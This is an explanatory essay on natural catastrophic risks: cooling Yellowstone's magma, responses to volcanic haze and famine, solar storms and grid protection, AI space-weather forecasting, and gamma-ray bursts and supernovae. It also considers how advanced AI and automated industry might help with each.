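Cooling the magma until it sets would be a more lasting solution. Brian Wilcox and three colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out a design for this in 2015. As described in The New Atlantis, it calls for a ring of 160 geothermal power stations around the caldera. Each station would pump water down one well, through the hot rock, and up another well to drive turbines. The wells would stop short of the magma. As the outer rock cooled, engineers would build a new, smaller ring about every 50 years.

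The stations would produce 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest US nuclear plant. The JPL team estimated a cost of $3.46 billion and thought the heat would be gone in less than 50,000 years (Rossi, 2024, *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work*). Wilcox expected the returning water to reach about 350 °C and the electricity to cost about $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (World Economic Forum, 2017, *NASA has a plan to prevent the Yellowstone Supervolcano erupting*).

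At that price, the stations would earn about $3 billion a year, enough to pay for the first ring almost at once. Michael Poland, who heads the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, told Rossi that such cost estimates are usually too low by a factor of about 100. If this one is too, the ring would cost $346 billion and earn only about $150 billion in its 50 years, which supports his view that electricity sales would not cover the cost.

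### How much heat there is to remove

USGS's *Questions About Drilling at Yellowstone*, from the US Geological Survey, puts the magma system at more than 10,000 cubic kilometres. The heat in it can be estimated from round values for rock. A cubic metre weighs about 2,500 kg, and each kilogram of melt gives off about 300,000 joules as it freezes. If all 10,000 cubic kilometres were molten, freezing them would release

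10¹³ m³ × 2,500 kg/m³ × 300,000 J/kg = 7.5 × 10²¹ J.

Yellowstone now leaks heat at about 6 gigawatts. Removing another 6 gigawatts would take about 40,000 years to freeze that much melt.

Very little of the reservoir is molten, however. If 10% of it is melt, freezing releases a tenth as much heat as it would in a fully molten reservoir. But the crystals are as hot as the melt and have to cool with it. If the whole reservoir must cool by 50 °C before the last of the melt solidifies, and each kilogram releases 1,000 joules per degree, the cooling adds 1.25 × 10²¹ joules, more than the freezing releases.

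| Assumption | Heat to remove | Time at 6 gigawatts | Power needed to finish in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully molten | 7.5 × 10²¹ J | 40,000 years | 4.8 terawatts |
| 10% molten, counting only freezing | 0.75 × 10²¹ J | 4,000 years | 0.5 terawatts |
| 10% molten, and all of it cools by 50 °C | 2.0 × 10²¹ J | 11,000 years | 1.3 terawatts |

The last row is the most realistic, and its 1.3 terawatts is more than a third of the world's average electricity use. Nearly 800 cubic metres of water would have to pass through the rock every second to carry away that much heat at 350 °C. Poland objected that even the JPL design would need more water than the region has. A closed system could reuse its water, though it would lose some in cracked rock.

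The heat must also reach the water, and rock conducts heat slowly. The time it takes to cross a distance L is roughly

t ≈ L² / κ,

where κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about one square millimetre per second for most rock. Doubling the distance between boreholes therefore quadruples the wait. The next table assumes a reservoir 12 km thick whose base is 17 km down, the depth that Poland, in *Why can’t we drill Yellowstone to stop eruptions and make power?*, gives for the upper of Yellowstone's two reservoirs.

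| Spacing of boreholes | Time for the heat to flow out | Number of boreholes | Total drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 32,000 years | 830 | 14,000 km |
| 100 m | 300 years | 83,000 | 1.4 million km |
| 20 m | 13 years | 2.1 million | 35 million km |

Without boreholes in the reservoir, heat from the middle would have to travel 6 km to the edge, which would take more than a million years.

A much more capable builder might be able to afford this. JPL's figures imply a drilling cost of about $2 million per kilometre. If the true cost is 100 times that, the 20-metre grid would cost about 65 years of the world's present output. In Binder's slowest scenario, output grows a thousandfold in 22 years, and the same project would then cost less than a month's output. The builder could then spend more to finish sooner by drilling holes closer together, up to the fastest pace that is safe for the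 volcano.

It is less certain that the holes would stay open. The deepest hole ever drilled, in north-west Russia, reached about 12 km before engineers gave up because the rock, at 180 °C, was too soft to drill. USGS's *Can we drill into Yellowstone to stop it from erupting?* warns that minerals crystallising from hot fluids would soon seal any hole near the magma. Poland expects thick, taffy-like melt to plug any hole that reaches the magma. Cold water and a strong lining might keep a hole open, and a superintelligence might find better materials. No law of physics appears to rule out keeping a hole open, but nobody has done it at Yellowstone's depths.

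Poland also compares the JPL scheme to dripping cold water into a boiling pot with the burner still on, because the hotspot under Yellowstone keeps supplying heat. This objection is weaker for a larger project. If the heat supplied from below roughly matches the 6 gigawatts that leak out, a project removing 1.3 terawatts would extract heat about 200 times faster than it arrives. But the hotspot would keep supplying heat after the magma had solidified, so some of the wells would have to run for as long as people wanted protection.

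The USGS's simpler objection to starting at Yellowstone is that another eruption on that scale may never happen there. Other supereruptions of the last 2.6 million years came from volcanoes in Argentina, Guatemala, Indonesia, Japan and New Zealand. To remove the risk altogether, an AI would have to cool every dangerous volcano, including those that volcanologists have not yet identified.

### Whether the work could set off an eruption

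Cooling can raise the pressure of magma. The crystals that form as magma freezes contain very little water, so the water stays in the remaining melt. A melt with 4% water by weight will have 6% once a third of it has crystallised. Eventually the melt can hold no more water and starts to bubble. Poland compares this to a can of soda in a freezer. Cassidy and colleagues cite modelling in which rapid cooling by large geothermal projects, like the JPL scheme, might trigger an eruption this way.

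Yellowstone's magma reservoir already has bubbles near its top. Seismic images described in TACC's *Inside Yellowstone’s Fiery Heart* (2025) best match rock with about 14% pore space, half of it filled with fluid bubbles and half with melt. Drillers would reach this layer before the rest of the reservoir.

Drilling alone looks less dangerous. Geothermal engineers have accidentally drilled into magma in Hawaii, Iceland and Kenya. Cassidy and colleagues count five cases, none of which caused an eruption. In Hawaii in 2005, magma rose 8 metres up the well and solidified. Modelling also suggests a borehole is unlikely to start an eruption, especially in the sticky, silica-rich magma typical of supervolcanoes.

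Five cases are few, though. Even if each had carried a 37% chance of an eruption, there would have been a one in ten chance of seeing none. The magma bodies were also small, and Cassidy and colleagues warn that a reservoir already rich in melt and under high pressure might respond quite differently. People would most want to cool reservoirs of that kind. Scientists plan to drill deliberately into the magma at Krafla, in Iceland, and a series of such experiments on small volcanoes could replace some of this guesswork with data.

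A slower method may therefore be the better choice even for a builder who could use the fastest. If a supereruption happens somewhere every 17,000 years and ten volcanoes share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 170,000 chance of erupting each year. Cooling one volcano in 13 years instead of 300 would then avoid about a 1 in 600 chance of a supereruption. If working faster raised the chance of triggering one by more than that, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can currently estimate the danger of rapid cooling nearly that precisely.

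Cassidy and colleagues conclude that such projects are too risky to attempt soon, but that the possible benefits justify research. A superintelligence might agree and spend its first decades on experiments. Prevention could eventually remove much of the danger, but people would still have to survive any eruption that came before it had succeeded at every dangerous volcano.

### Clearing the haze or offsetting the cold

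After an eruption, aircraft could spray the stratosphere with a harmless substance that makes the sulphate droplets clump together. Larger droplets block less sunlight for their mass and fall sooner. Cassidy and colleagues list possible side effects, including more concentrated acid rain and sudden changes in regional climate. The sulphate would fall anyway, so spraying would mostly change where and how quickly it fell.

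Scale is the main practical problem. A supereruption might leave a billion tonnes of sulphate in the air. If the spray had to weigh only 1% as much, aircraft carrying 20 tonnes each would need 500,000 flights, or about 5,500 a day for three months. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has tested a suitable substance on this scale. The planes would also have to be ready before the eruption, because a fleet that took three years to build would arrive after much of the haze had gone.

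Xu and colleagues instead studied releasing greenhouse gases to cancel the cooling. Using a simple climate model, they found carbon dioxide and methane unsuitable. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would take about 80 years at the present rate of emissions, and much of it would still be warming the planet centuries after the haze had cleared. Certain fluorinated gases trap far more heat per tonne, and some break down sooner. Xu and colleagues calculated that releasing billions of tonnes of these gases could offset most of the cooling, and named hexafluorobutadiene and methyl fluoride as candidates.

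A billion tonnes of methyl fluoride would contain 560 million tonnes of fluorine. Extracting that much from fluorspar, the main ore, would take more than 120 years at the present rate of mining, so the gas would need to be stored long before the eruption. Automated industry could speed up the mining if there is enough ore. But uncertainty about the haze would make the dose hard to choose. A release sized to offset 5 °C of cooling would overheat the planet if the eruption cooled it by only 1.5 °C. Warming gases might prevent killing frosts, but they would not restore the sunlight that crops need.

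### Food with little sunlight

Although Denkenberger has worked on prevention, he thinks people should first prepare foods that do not need sunlight, because these would avert most of the harm.

Farms already grow more grain than people need for energy. One person needs about 0.6 kg a day, so eight billion people need about 1.75 billion tonnes a year. The world harvests about 3 billion tonnes, much of which becomes animal feed and fuel. In principle, a harvest 40% smaller could still give everyone enough calories, if people ate nearly all of it and it reached those who needed it. Stored grain could feed everyone for about another six months. But with no harvest at all for five years, people would need nearly 9 billion tonnes, about ten times what is in storage.

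Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that people could fill such a gap by turning dead plants and fossil fuels into food. Mushrooms can grow on wood, enzymes can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some protein-rich bacteria live on natural gas. They compared the energy in these raw materials with what humanity would eat in five years and judged that there was enough for everyone. This was a rough estimate of what is possible, and it gives little indication of how quickly anyone could build the factories.

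Later estimates took construction into account. García Martínez and colleagues (2022) calculated that if builders worked around the clock, factories growing bacteria on natural gas could meet 7 to 11% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year, enough for roughly 560 to 880 million people. Seaweed production might expand faster. Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated farms in tropical seas during a severe nuclear winter, which would darken and cool the Earth much as a large eruption might. Within 9 to 14 months, the simulated farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand, including seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. Because of seaweed's iodine content, people could safely get only about 15% of their diet from it directly, equivalent to the full diets of about 1.2 billion people. The main bottleneck was making enough rope for the farms.

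An AI running automated industry could remove bottlenecks such as shortages of rope and factories, especially if it built the factories in advance. It could also help governments ration food and keep trade going. Without rationing and trade, hundreds of millions of people might starve even though there was enough food elsewhere.

Preventing extinction would require much less. If these measures fed only 1% of today's population, 80 million people would survive, far more than were alive at the time of Toba. Whether they could rebuild is less certain, and a war over food could kill many of them.

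## Solar flares and geomagnetic storms

Unlike a supereruption, a solar storm would do little harm to crops. It would mostly damage power grids and satellites, so it threatens modern civilisation more than human survival. No known method could stop an eruption on the Sun. The flare before the great storm of 1859 released about 5 × 10²⁵ joules, roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in 80,000 years. But people can protect grids and satellites from a storm's effects.

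### Light, particles and plasma

The Sun's magnetic field stores energy in twisted loops above sunspots. When the loops suddenly reconnect into a simpler arrangement, they release this energy in several forms. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* (French, 2026) divides the effects on Earth into radio blackouts, radiation storms and geomagnetic storms.

| What leaves the Sun | Time to reach Earth | Main harm |
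|---|---|---|
| Flare: a burst of light, including X-rays and ultraviolet | 8 minutes | Radio blackouts |
| Energetic particles, mostly protons | Minutes to hours | Radiation damage to satellites, loss of ozone |
| Coronal mass ejection: a cloud of magnetised plasma (electrically charged gas) | Usually one to five days | Geomagnetic storms, which disrupt power grids |

A coronal mass ejection can carry 10 billion tonnes of plasma, according to Allianz Commercial's *Here comes the Sun*. When it hits Earth's magnetic field, it drives strong, rapidly changing electric currents in the upper atmosphere. These currents create electric fields in the ground, which drive further currents into power lines through the grid's connections to the ground (Europhysics News, 2025).

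A field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200 km line would produce 1,000 volts, enough to drive 200 amps through a circuit with a total resistance of 5 ohms. Transformers are built for current that reverses 50 or 60 times a second, but this current changes over minutes. It magnetises a transformer's iron core too strongly in one direction, so stray magnetic fields heat the surrounding metal and can ruin the insulation. The transformer also disturbs the grid's voltage, which may cause safety equipment to disconnect lines.

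A geomagnetic storm can black out a region even if few transformers burn out. In 1989 one cut off power to six million people in Quebec for nine hours, according to Engadget's *Not all tech survives solar storms, here's what's most at risk*.

### The Carrington event

On 1 September 1859 the English astronomer Richard Carrington saw a flare on the Sun. About 17.6 hours later, plasma from the Sun reached Earth and disrupted the telegraph network. It had travelled at an average of nearly 2,400 km/s.

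Estimates of the damage a similar storm would do today vary widely. *Impact and mitigation strategy for future solar flares* (Lingam and Loeb, 2017) cites worldwide losses of up to $10 trillion and a recovery lasting several years. A 2026 study of the United States gives much lower figures. In its worst case, a once-in-250-years storm, up to 5 million Americans would lose power and the economy would lose $1.81 billion a day, according to the science writer Sidder. If the whole world lost four times as much, losses would take almost four years to reach $10 trillion.

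Five million people are about 1.5% of the US population. The rest of the country could send food, fuel and repair crews, which makes a collapse of civilisation unlikely. But the study did not fully model how one grid failure leads to others, or the effects of a storm during a heatwave or hurricane. The worst case would be the loss of many large transformers at once, because manufacturers build them to order and replacing one can take more than a year.

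### Storms recorded in tree rings

Trees preserve evidence of much larger particle storms. Particles from space produce radiocarbon when they hit the atmosphere, and trees absorb it as they grow. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a sharp rise in radiocarbon in the AD 775 growth ring of a Japanese cedar. Researchers now call such spikes Miyake events.

At first, a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst seemed a possible cause. But according to *Full Dynamical Model (SOCOL:14C-Ex) of 14C Atmospheric Production and Transport* (2026), ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica show a spike in beryllium-10 from the same time, which rules out gamma rays. *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares* (Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin, 2026) counts seven such solar storms and two candidates in the past 15,000 years, and estimates an average of one roughly every 1,500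 years. At that rate, the chance of one in the next century is about 6%.

Ancient societies did not notice these storms, because the atmosphere and Earth's magnetic field protect people on the ground. According to the same review, a Miyake event today could instantly destroy nearly all spacecraft, except perhaps those in low orbits near the equator.

The Carrington event left no detectable radiocarbon spike, so a storm can be disastrous for power grids without being an extreme particle storm. The reverse may also be true. *Modelling Cosmic Radiation Events in the Tree-ring Radiocarbon Record* (2022) estimates that the event of 774–775 would have had to be more than ten times as large as the Carrington event. The 2026 review cites newer work suggesting that strong but not extraordinary flares are the more likely source, since the strongest particle storms measured so far did not come from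 the strongest flares.

### Superflares on Sun-like stars

A superflare is a flare far more energetic than any measured on the Sun. To find out how often they happen, Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century*, searched four years of Kepler space telescope observations of 56,450 stars with temperatures and brightnesses near the Sun's. This is equivalent to observing one star for about 220,000 years.

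The search found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 stars by looking for sudden brightening and checking the images to make sure the light came from the right star. Superflares above 10²⁷ joules (10³⁴ erg) occurred about once every 116 years per star. Such a flare would release about 14 times as much energy as the strongest solar flare of the space age, in October 2003.

Earlier studies found much lower rates, partly because they excluded stars whose rotation periods astronomers could not measure. This probably removed many of the stars most like the Sun. According to the 2026 review, if Kepler had observed the Sun as a distant star, the standard method would have found its correct rotation period only about 3% of the time.

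The estimates for flares above 10²⁷ joules still differ enormously:

| Evidence | Average time between superflares |
|---|---|
| Kepler stars, including those with unknown rotation | 116 years |
| Ordinary solar flares, extrapolated to higher energies | 240 years |
| Kepler stars with measured rotation periods of 20 to 40 days | 6,000 years |
| X-ray measurements of solar flares, extrapolated | More than 1 million years |

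The Sun may also be calmer than the stars that flared. Vasilyev and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 study that about 30% of the flaring stars have a companion star, which could produce or trigger the flares. Their counts also suggest that some stars flare more often than others. In a narrower sample of 32,450 stars that vary in brightness about as little as the Sun, they found 1,501 superflares on 1,383 stars, so 118 were repeats. If every star flared at the same rate, only about 34 would have been repeats. Some of the extra repeats could arise because flares are easier to detect on some stars than on others.

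A reanalysis in *Placing the Solar System in its Astrophysical Context* (2025) found superflares on the most Sun-like stars even more often, about once every 30 years. It still concluded that the Sun's rate is far lower, because the tree-ring record shows no solar event large enough to count as a superflare. That argument assumes superflares leave radiocarbon behind, but on some active stars, strong magnetic fields may hold back the plasma during a superflare and let few particles escape. *Comparing the Sun to Sun-like stars* (2025) raises a separate doubt, because dark spots dominate the brightness changes in some of these stars, whereas bright patches dominate the Sun's.

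The disagreement matters less for extinction risk than it seems to. If the highest rate in the table applies to the Sun, humans have survived about 1,700 superflares in 200,000 years; otherwise, solar superflares are rarer than estimates from the Kepler stars. As with ordinary solar storms, though, that record doesn't show how a civilisation that depends on electricity would fare.

### Effects on life at the surface

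The light from a superflare would not scorch the Earth. If the Sun released 10²⁷ joules in a flare, each square metre facing it at Earth's distance would receive about 3,500 joules, roughly what ordinary sunlight delivers in three seconds. A flare as large as the largest in the Kepler sample, with about 100 times as much energy, would deliver less than five minutes' worth. Much of this would be ultraviolet light that the upper atmosphere absorbs.

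Particles could do more harm because they break up nitrogen molecules high in the atmosphere. This forms nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Terrestrial effects of possible astrophysical sources of an AD 774-775 increase* (2013) modelled several versions of the Miyake event and found that the skin-damaging effect of sunlight would rise by at most 14%, 87% or 160%, depending on the scenario. Some plants might also grow less well. The study ruled out the most damaging kind of particle storm because there is no historical evidence of such harm.

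*Atmospheric impacts of the strongest known solar particle storm of 775 AD* later modeled the event as 40 to 50 times stronger than any particle storm recorded by instruments. In this model, the storm would disturb the polar stratosphere for at least a year and change winter temperatures in parts of the northern hemisphere. The effects predicted by both models fall far short of human extinction.

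Both describe the largest known storms, but a superflare could in principle send out more particles. Moon rocks contain aluminium-26, which builds up over about a million years of exposure to solar particles. The amount is consistent with ordinary solar activity plus Miyake events at roughly their known rate, so far larger storms are unlikely to be frequent. The Earth is more exposed when its magnetic field weakens, which happens several times per million years and lasts a few thousand years each time. Humans survived one such period about 41,000 years ago.

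### Protecting the grid

Grid operators can reduce the danger from a geomagnetic storm by postponing maintenance and connecting as many lines as possible, which spreads the induced current over more equipment. A blocking device, usually a capacitor between a transformer and the ground, lets ordinary alternating current through but stops the slowly changing current that the storm induces. But the device can divert this current to other transformers, so engineers have to plan for the whole network.

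A report described in Enlit World's *Europe Energy Briefs* recommends considering these blockers for nuclear power stations and other safety-critical sites. It also warns that generators might disconnect early to avoid damage, leaving the grid short of power. Spare transformers would shorten repairs if protection failed. Maps of underground electric fields can help planners decide where to put this equipment. USGS finds that the eastern and midwestern United States are the most exposed to a storm like Carrington's.

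A complete shutdown would protect transformers best, but it is expensive. The United States produces about $80 billion of goods and services a day. If a one-day national blackout cost half of that, it would match the cost of 22 days of outages in the worst case Sidder reports. Partial measures make more sense unless operators expect widespread permanent damage.

Some operators have already used such measures. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) cites a study of how New Zealand's power network limited induced currents during the severe storm of May 2024. A 1989 storm knocked out Quebec's grid, but better preparation helped power companies in the United States and Canada avoid significant disruptions in a recent severe storm, according to Engadget's *IBM and NASA made an open-source AI model for predicting solar weather*.

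### Warnings and AI forecasts

Telescopes can usually detect a coronal mass ejection leaving the Sun a day or more before it arrives. They cannot reliably show the direction of its magnetic field, which largely determines how severe the geomagnetic storm will be. Spacecraft measure the field directly at L1, a point about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. Plasma travelling at 800 km/s takes about half an hour to reach Earth from there, but at 2,000 km/s it takes less than 13 minutes.

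Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that predicts where a storm is likely to cause damage, 30 to 60 minutes before it arrives. Longer warnings require forecasting the Sun itself. Surya, an AI model from NASA and IBM, was trained on years of solar images to predict future ones. In *Surya*, Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to predict whether a flare of at least medium strength (class M or X) would occur within 24 hours.

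Surya scored 0.436 on the true skill statistic, against 0.358 for AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. The statistic is the share of flare periods a model predicts minus the share of quiet periods for which it gives a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Combined with two other published scores, these figures imply that Surya predicted about 46% of the flare periods and about a quarter of its warnings were false, while AlexNet predicted about 40% and about half of its warnings were false.

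Surya is better, but it missed more than half of the flare periods. Roy and colleagues call it a proof of concept that they have not optimised for operational use. Many of the flares it predicts are harmless to power grids. It can forecast the speed of the solar wind four days ahead with a typical error of 76 km/s. However, the speeds in its data never exceeded about 880 km/s, far below the speed of the plasma in the Carrington event.

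NASA (2026) reports that a later machine-learning model can predict new active regions, where eruptions often begin, up to 12 hours before they appear. The model that NASA and IBM released in September 2026 maps the Moon, as *A rough guide for going back to the Moon* (Martineau, 2026) explains, so it is not a successor to Surya.

*Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (Upendran and Ferdousi, 2026) points out that the largest storms have the fewest training examples. A superintelligence could learn more from physics and from other stars, but it would probably still need better measurements. Automated factories could build enough spacecraft that some were always between Earth and the Sun, ten times as far from Earth as L1. These would give about two hours' warning even of plasma travelling at 2,000 km/s.

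### A magnetic shield between the Sun and Earth

Lingam and Loeb proposed deflecting energetic particles before they arrive. Their shield is a loop of wire with the same radius as Earth, placed at L1. An electric current in the loop creates a magnetic field, which bends the path of a charged particle into a curve with radius

r ≈ E / (qcB),

where E is the particle's energy, q its charge, c the speed of light and B the strength of the field. They set r equal to the distance between the loop and Earth, and found that a proton with an energy of about 1 billion electronvolts requires a field of 2.2 nanotesla. The strong part of the field is only about as wide as the loop, so the proton turns by about half a degree. Over 1.5 million km, that is enough to move it about one Earth diameter off course.

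The loop would need a current of 22,000 amps. A copper wire 2 cm thick would weigh about 100,000 tonnes and cost about $100 billion to launch at $1,000 per kilogram. Its resistance would turn about 1 terawatt into heat, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity use. Lingam and Loeb calculated that the wire would reach 1,627 kelvin (about 1,350 °C), above copper's melting point. A thicker wire would stay cooler but weigh more, while a superconducting one would waste much less power.

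The shield has larger problems than heat. It would not affect the light from a flare. It is also weak along its axis, though Lingam and Loeb suggest adding loops to strengthen it there. Energetic particles spiral along the Sun's magnetic field and can approach from many directions, so many would never pass near a loop at L1.

The shield would also have almost no effect on a coronal mass ejection. Its 2.2-nanotesla field would exert only about a thousandth of the pressure of the ordinary solar wind, and a coronal mass ejection pushes much harder than that wind. Power grids would remain exposed, even though Lingam and Loeb attribute most of the economic losses from geomagnetic storms to grid damage. Blocking devices and spare transformers would protect the grids more directly.

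### When the AI loses power

A severe storm could also disable the AI systems meant to manage the response, which is the common-cause failure described earlier. These systems need electricity to run and communication links to reach engineers, and a storm can disrupt both while the grid is failing.

Data centres may be among the first large customers to lose grid power in a shortage. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US government authorised grid operators to tell data centres to switch to backup power (Fortune, 2026). In May, because of unusually hot weather, the government allowed PJM, the grid operator for northern Virginia and much of the surrounding region, to reduce the supply to data centres (Bove, 2026).

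Backup generators work only while they have fuel. A 100-megawatt data centre running on diesel would need about 650,000 litres a day, or some 20 tanker loads. Uptime Institute (2024) warns that fuel suppliers have limited ability to meet a surge in demand and may not have enough tankers. In a long blackout, hospitals and water companies would also need fuel.

A superintelligence could prepare for this by running in data centres that have their own power stations and stored fuel. Induced currents are dangerous mainly in long power lines, so these centres could disconnect from the grid and keep running. Several centres on different continents would be less likely to fail together. The AI would still need working communications to direct repairs, and a Miyake event could destroy most satellites. Blocking devices, spare transformers and written emergency plans would still work without the AI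 if people had installed the equipment and practised the plans before the storm.

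## Gamma-ray bursts and nearby supernovae

Exploding stars could harm life on Earth more than solar flares do, but dangerous explosions are extremely rare. Ord estimates the existential risk from them at 1 in a billion per century, the smallest in his table. They matter for the strong claim because no known method can stop them, and the most dangerous kind gives no warning once it has begun.

A supernova is the explosion of a star. Most occur when a star with more than about 8.5 times the Sun's mass runs out of fuel and its core collapses. Others occur when a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a smaller star, explodes while orbiting close to a companion. A gamma-ray burst is a brief flash of gamma rays in two narrow, opposite jets. Bursts longer than two seconds mostly come from the deaths of very massive stars, while shorter ones probably come from mergers of neutron stars, the tiny remnants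 that some supernovae leave.

### How a burst damages life

Almost none of the gamma rays would reach the ground. Like the particles from a solar storm, they would produce nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere. One of these, nitric oxide, destroys ozone:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂.

Further reactions turn the nitrogen dioxide back into nitric oxide, so one molecule can destroy many ozone molecules.

Thomas, Melott and colleagues (2005), in *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth*, simulated the effect of a typical burst at three distances.

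| Distance of burst | Energy reaching Earth per square metre | Largest global ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 light-years | 10 kJ | 16% |
| 6,500 light-years | 100 kJ | 36–38% |
| 2,000 light-years | 1,000 kJ | 65% |

The last row is the least certain, because the model was probably not suited to so much radiation. Sunlight delivers 100 kJ per square metre in little more than a minute, so the harm comes from chemistry rather than heat. A tenfold increase in energy only about doubles the ozone loss. After the burst in the middle row, ozone would stay at least 10% below normal for five to seven years and take 10 to 12 years to recover fully. The nitrogen oxides disappear only as air sinks out of the stratosphere and rain washes them away.

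Less ozone lets through more UVB, the ultraviolet light that damages DNA. Thomas, Jackman and colleagues estimated in *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst* that halving the ozone roughly triples the UVB at the surface. By the same scaling, the middle burst would about double it. Thomas and colleagues calculated that DNA damage would reach 16 times the normal global average in the worst places, although strong sunlight puts the tropics above that average even in ordinary years. Experiments suggest that many marine microorganisms die at just over twice the average. Plankton and the fish that depend on them would suffer badly, and crops would grow less well.

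### Dangerous distances and rates

Researchers generally assume that a global ozone loss of 30 to 50% could cause a mass extinction, according to *X-Ray Luminous Supernovae* (2022). A gamma-ray burst could cause that much loss from thousands of light-years away because its jets concentrate the energy. A supernova radiates in all directions, so it has to be much closer.

Estimates of the distance at which a supernova is dangerous have grown. A 2003 calculation gave 26 light-years. Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, modelled the cosmic rays (fast charged particles) from a supernova and raised the distance to about 65 light-years. They also cited evidence that supernovae with long-lasting X-ray emission could have significant effects from 160 light-years away. The estimated distance depends heavily on how many cosmic rays a supernova produces. *Sharp Rise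 in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024), which considered radiation doses instead of ozone, gives 59 light-years for one published model of the cosmic rays and 10 to 26 for others.

Radioactive iron in sediments and lunar soil points to a supernova near Earth about 3 million years ago. No mass extinction occurred at that time, and *Distances to Recent Near-Earth Supernovae From Geological and Lunar 60Fe* (2023) concludes that the star must have been more than 65 light-years away.

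*On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (Piran and Jimenez, 2014) estimated a 50% chance that at least one long gamma-ray burst had delivered 100 kJ per square metre to Earth in the past 500 million years. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (Gowanlock, 2016) simulated the positions of stars and the directions of jets, and found about a 35% chance in a billion years. Long bursts seem to favour regions with few elements heavier than helium. If they happen only there, recent bursts have been confined to the outer Milky Way, and the chance at Earth's position falls to about 10%. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (Quintana, Wright and Martínez García, 2025) estimated about 2.5 near-Earth supernovae per billion years.

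| Estimate | Average chance per century |
|---|---|
| Bursts, Piran and Jimenez | 1 in 7 million |
| Bursts, Gowanlock | 1 in 23 million |
| Bursts, Gowanlock, outer galaxy only | 1 in 95 million |
| Supernovae, Quintana and colleagues | 1 in 4 million |

These are chances of serious damage to life, not of human extinction. For bursts alone, Ord's estimate would be consistent with these chances if between 1 in 10 and 1 in 140 of those bursts caused an existential catastrophe.

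Piran and Jimenez also overstated the damage. They gave an average ozone loss of 91% for a burst of 100 kJ per square metre, but in the work they cite, 91% is the loss at a single altitude, 32 km. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, repeat the 91% figure and still conclude that bursts are unlikely to end complex life in Earth's part of the galaxy. They expect a mass extinction among surface species, but water and soil would protect many others. The continents are now so spread out that no burst could strike all the land directly.

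### The brightest burst on record

On 9 October 2022, the most energetic burst ever observed, GRB 221009A, reached Earth from about two billion light-years away. *A Significant Sudden Ionospheric Disturbance associated with Gamma-Ray Burst GRB 221009A* (2022) reports that the burst disturbed the lower ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, about as much as a solar flare does. The evidence came from radio waves that reflect off this layer.

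Piersanti and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the burst also affected the ionosphere higher up. *Reassessment of Ionospheric Responses to GRB 221009A* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect. Data from 1,161 satellite-navigation receivers showed no sudden rise in the number of electrons. The supposed electric signal recurred on every orbit of the satellite that had measured it, and a change in currents near the equator had peaked 12 minutes before the burst arrived. The paper did not re-examine the radio data, so the disturbance lower down may well have been real.

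The same burst at 6,500 light-years would have delivered roughly 100 billion times as much energy per square metre. Only bursts within the Milky Way or very close to it are dangerous. Piran and Jimenez found practically no lethal bursts beyond about 100,000 light-years.

### Why no warning can outrun a burst

A telescope on Earth would detect the burst only when it struck, because no signal can travel faster than light. A spacecraft stationed beside the star could not give earlier warning, since its radio message would reach Earth no sooner than the gamma rays.

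Signs that the star is about to explode can still reach Earth before the explosion's radiation. Light that leaves the star a year before it explodes arrives a year before that radiation, however far away the star is. In its last days, a massive star also gives off large numbers of neutrinos, particles that escape directly from its core. Large enough detectors might pick them up and give hours of warning.

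Supernovae allow more time to respond than gamma-ray bursts. Magnetic fields in space bend the paths of a supernova's cosmic rays, so most of them arrive after the light and can keep arriving for thousands of years. People would see the explosion first and could prepare for much of the damage.

### Which stars to watch

Astronomers can look for stars that are close to exploding. *Unveiling the Milky Way with a Gaia DR3 census of OB-type stars* (Quintana, Maltsev and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 105,971 hot stars within 6,500 light-years and identified 3,998 that will probably end as supernovae. Only six of these are within about 410 light-years, and none is expected to explode in the next 5 million years. The nearest, Spica, is 250 light-years away.

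The dates for individual stars are rough. Estimates of when Spica will explode range from about 6 million to 22 million years from now. The catalogue omits cool supergiants such as Betelgeuse. Estimates of Betelgeuse's remaining life range from less than 1,000 years to most of a million, depending on how astronomers interpret its pulsations, but it is about 720 light-years away, too far to do serious harm. Astronomers can therefore nearly rule out a dangerous supernova from a massive star in the coming centuries. They need a separate search for white dwarfs, which are faint but much easier to find within 65 light-years than farther away.

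Bursts are harder to rule out because the search has to cover thousands of light-years and establish where each star's poles point. The best-known candidate is WR 104, a pair of massive stars surrounded by a spiral of dust, though nobody knows whether it will produce a burst. *The prototype colliding-wind pinwheel WR 104* (2007) warned that the spiral seems to be almost face-on to Earth, and that a burst could have significant effects if Earth is within about 12° of the jet's axis. According to *Can the dust eclipses in WR 104 provide constraints on the system's inclination?* (2026), images suggest that the orbit is tilted 16° from face-on, but the stars' spectra suggest 34° or more. Earth would be outside the jet in either case, though only just if the images are right.

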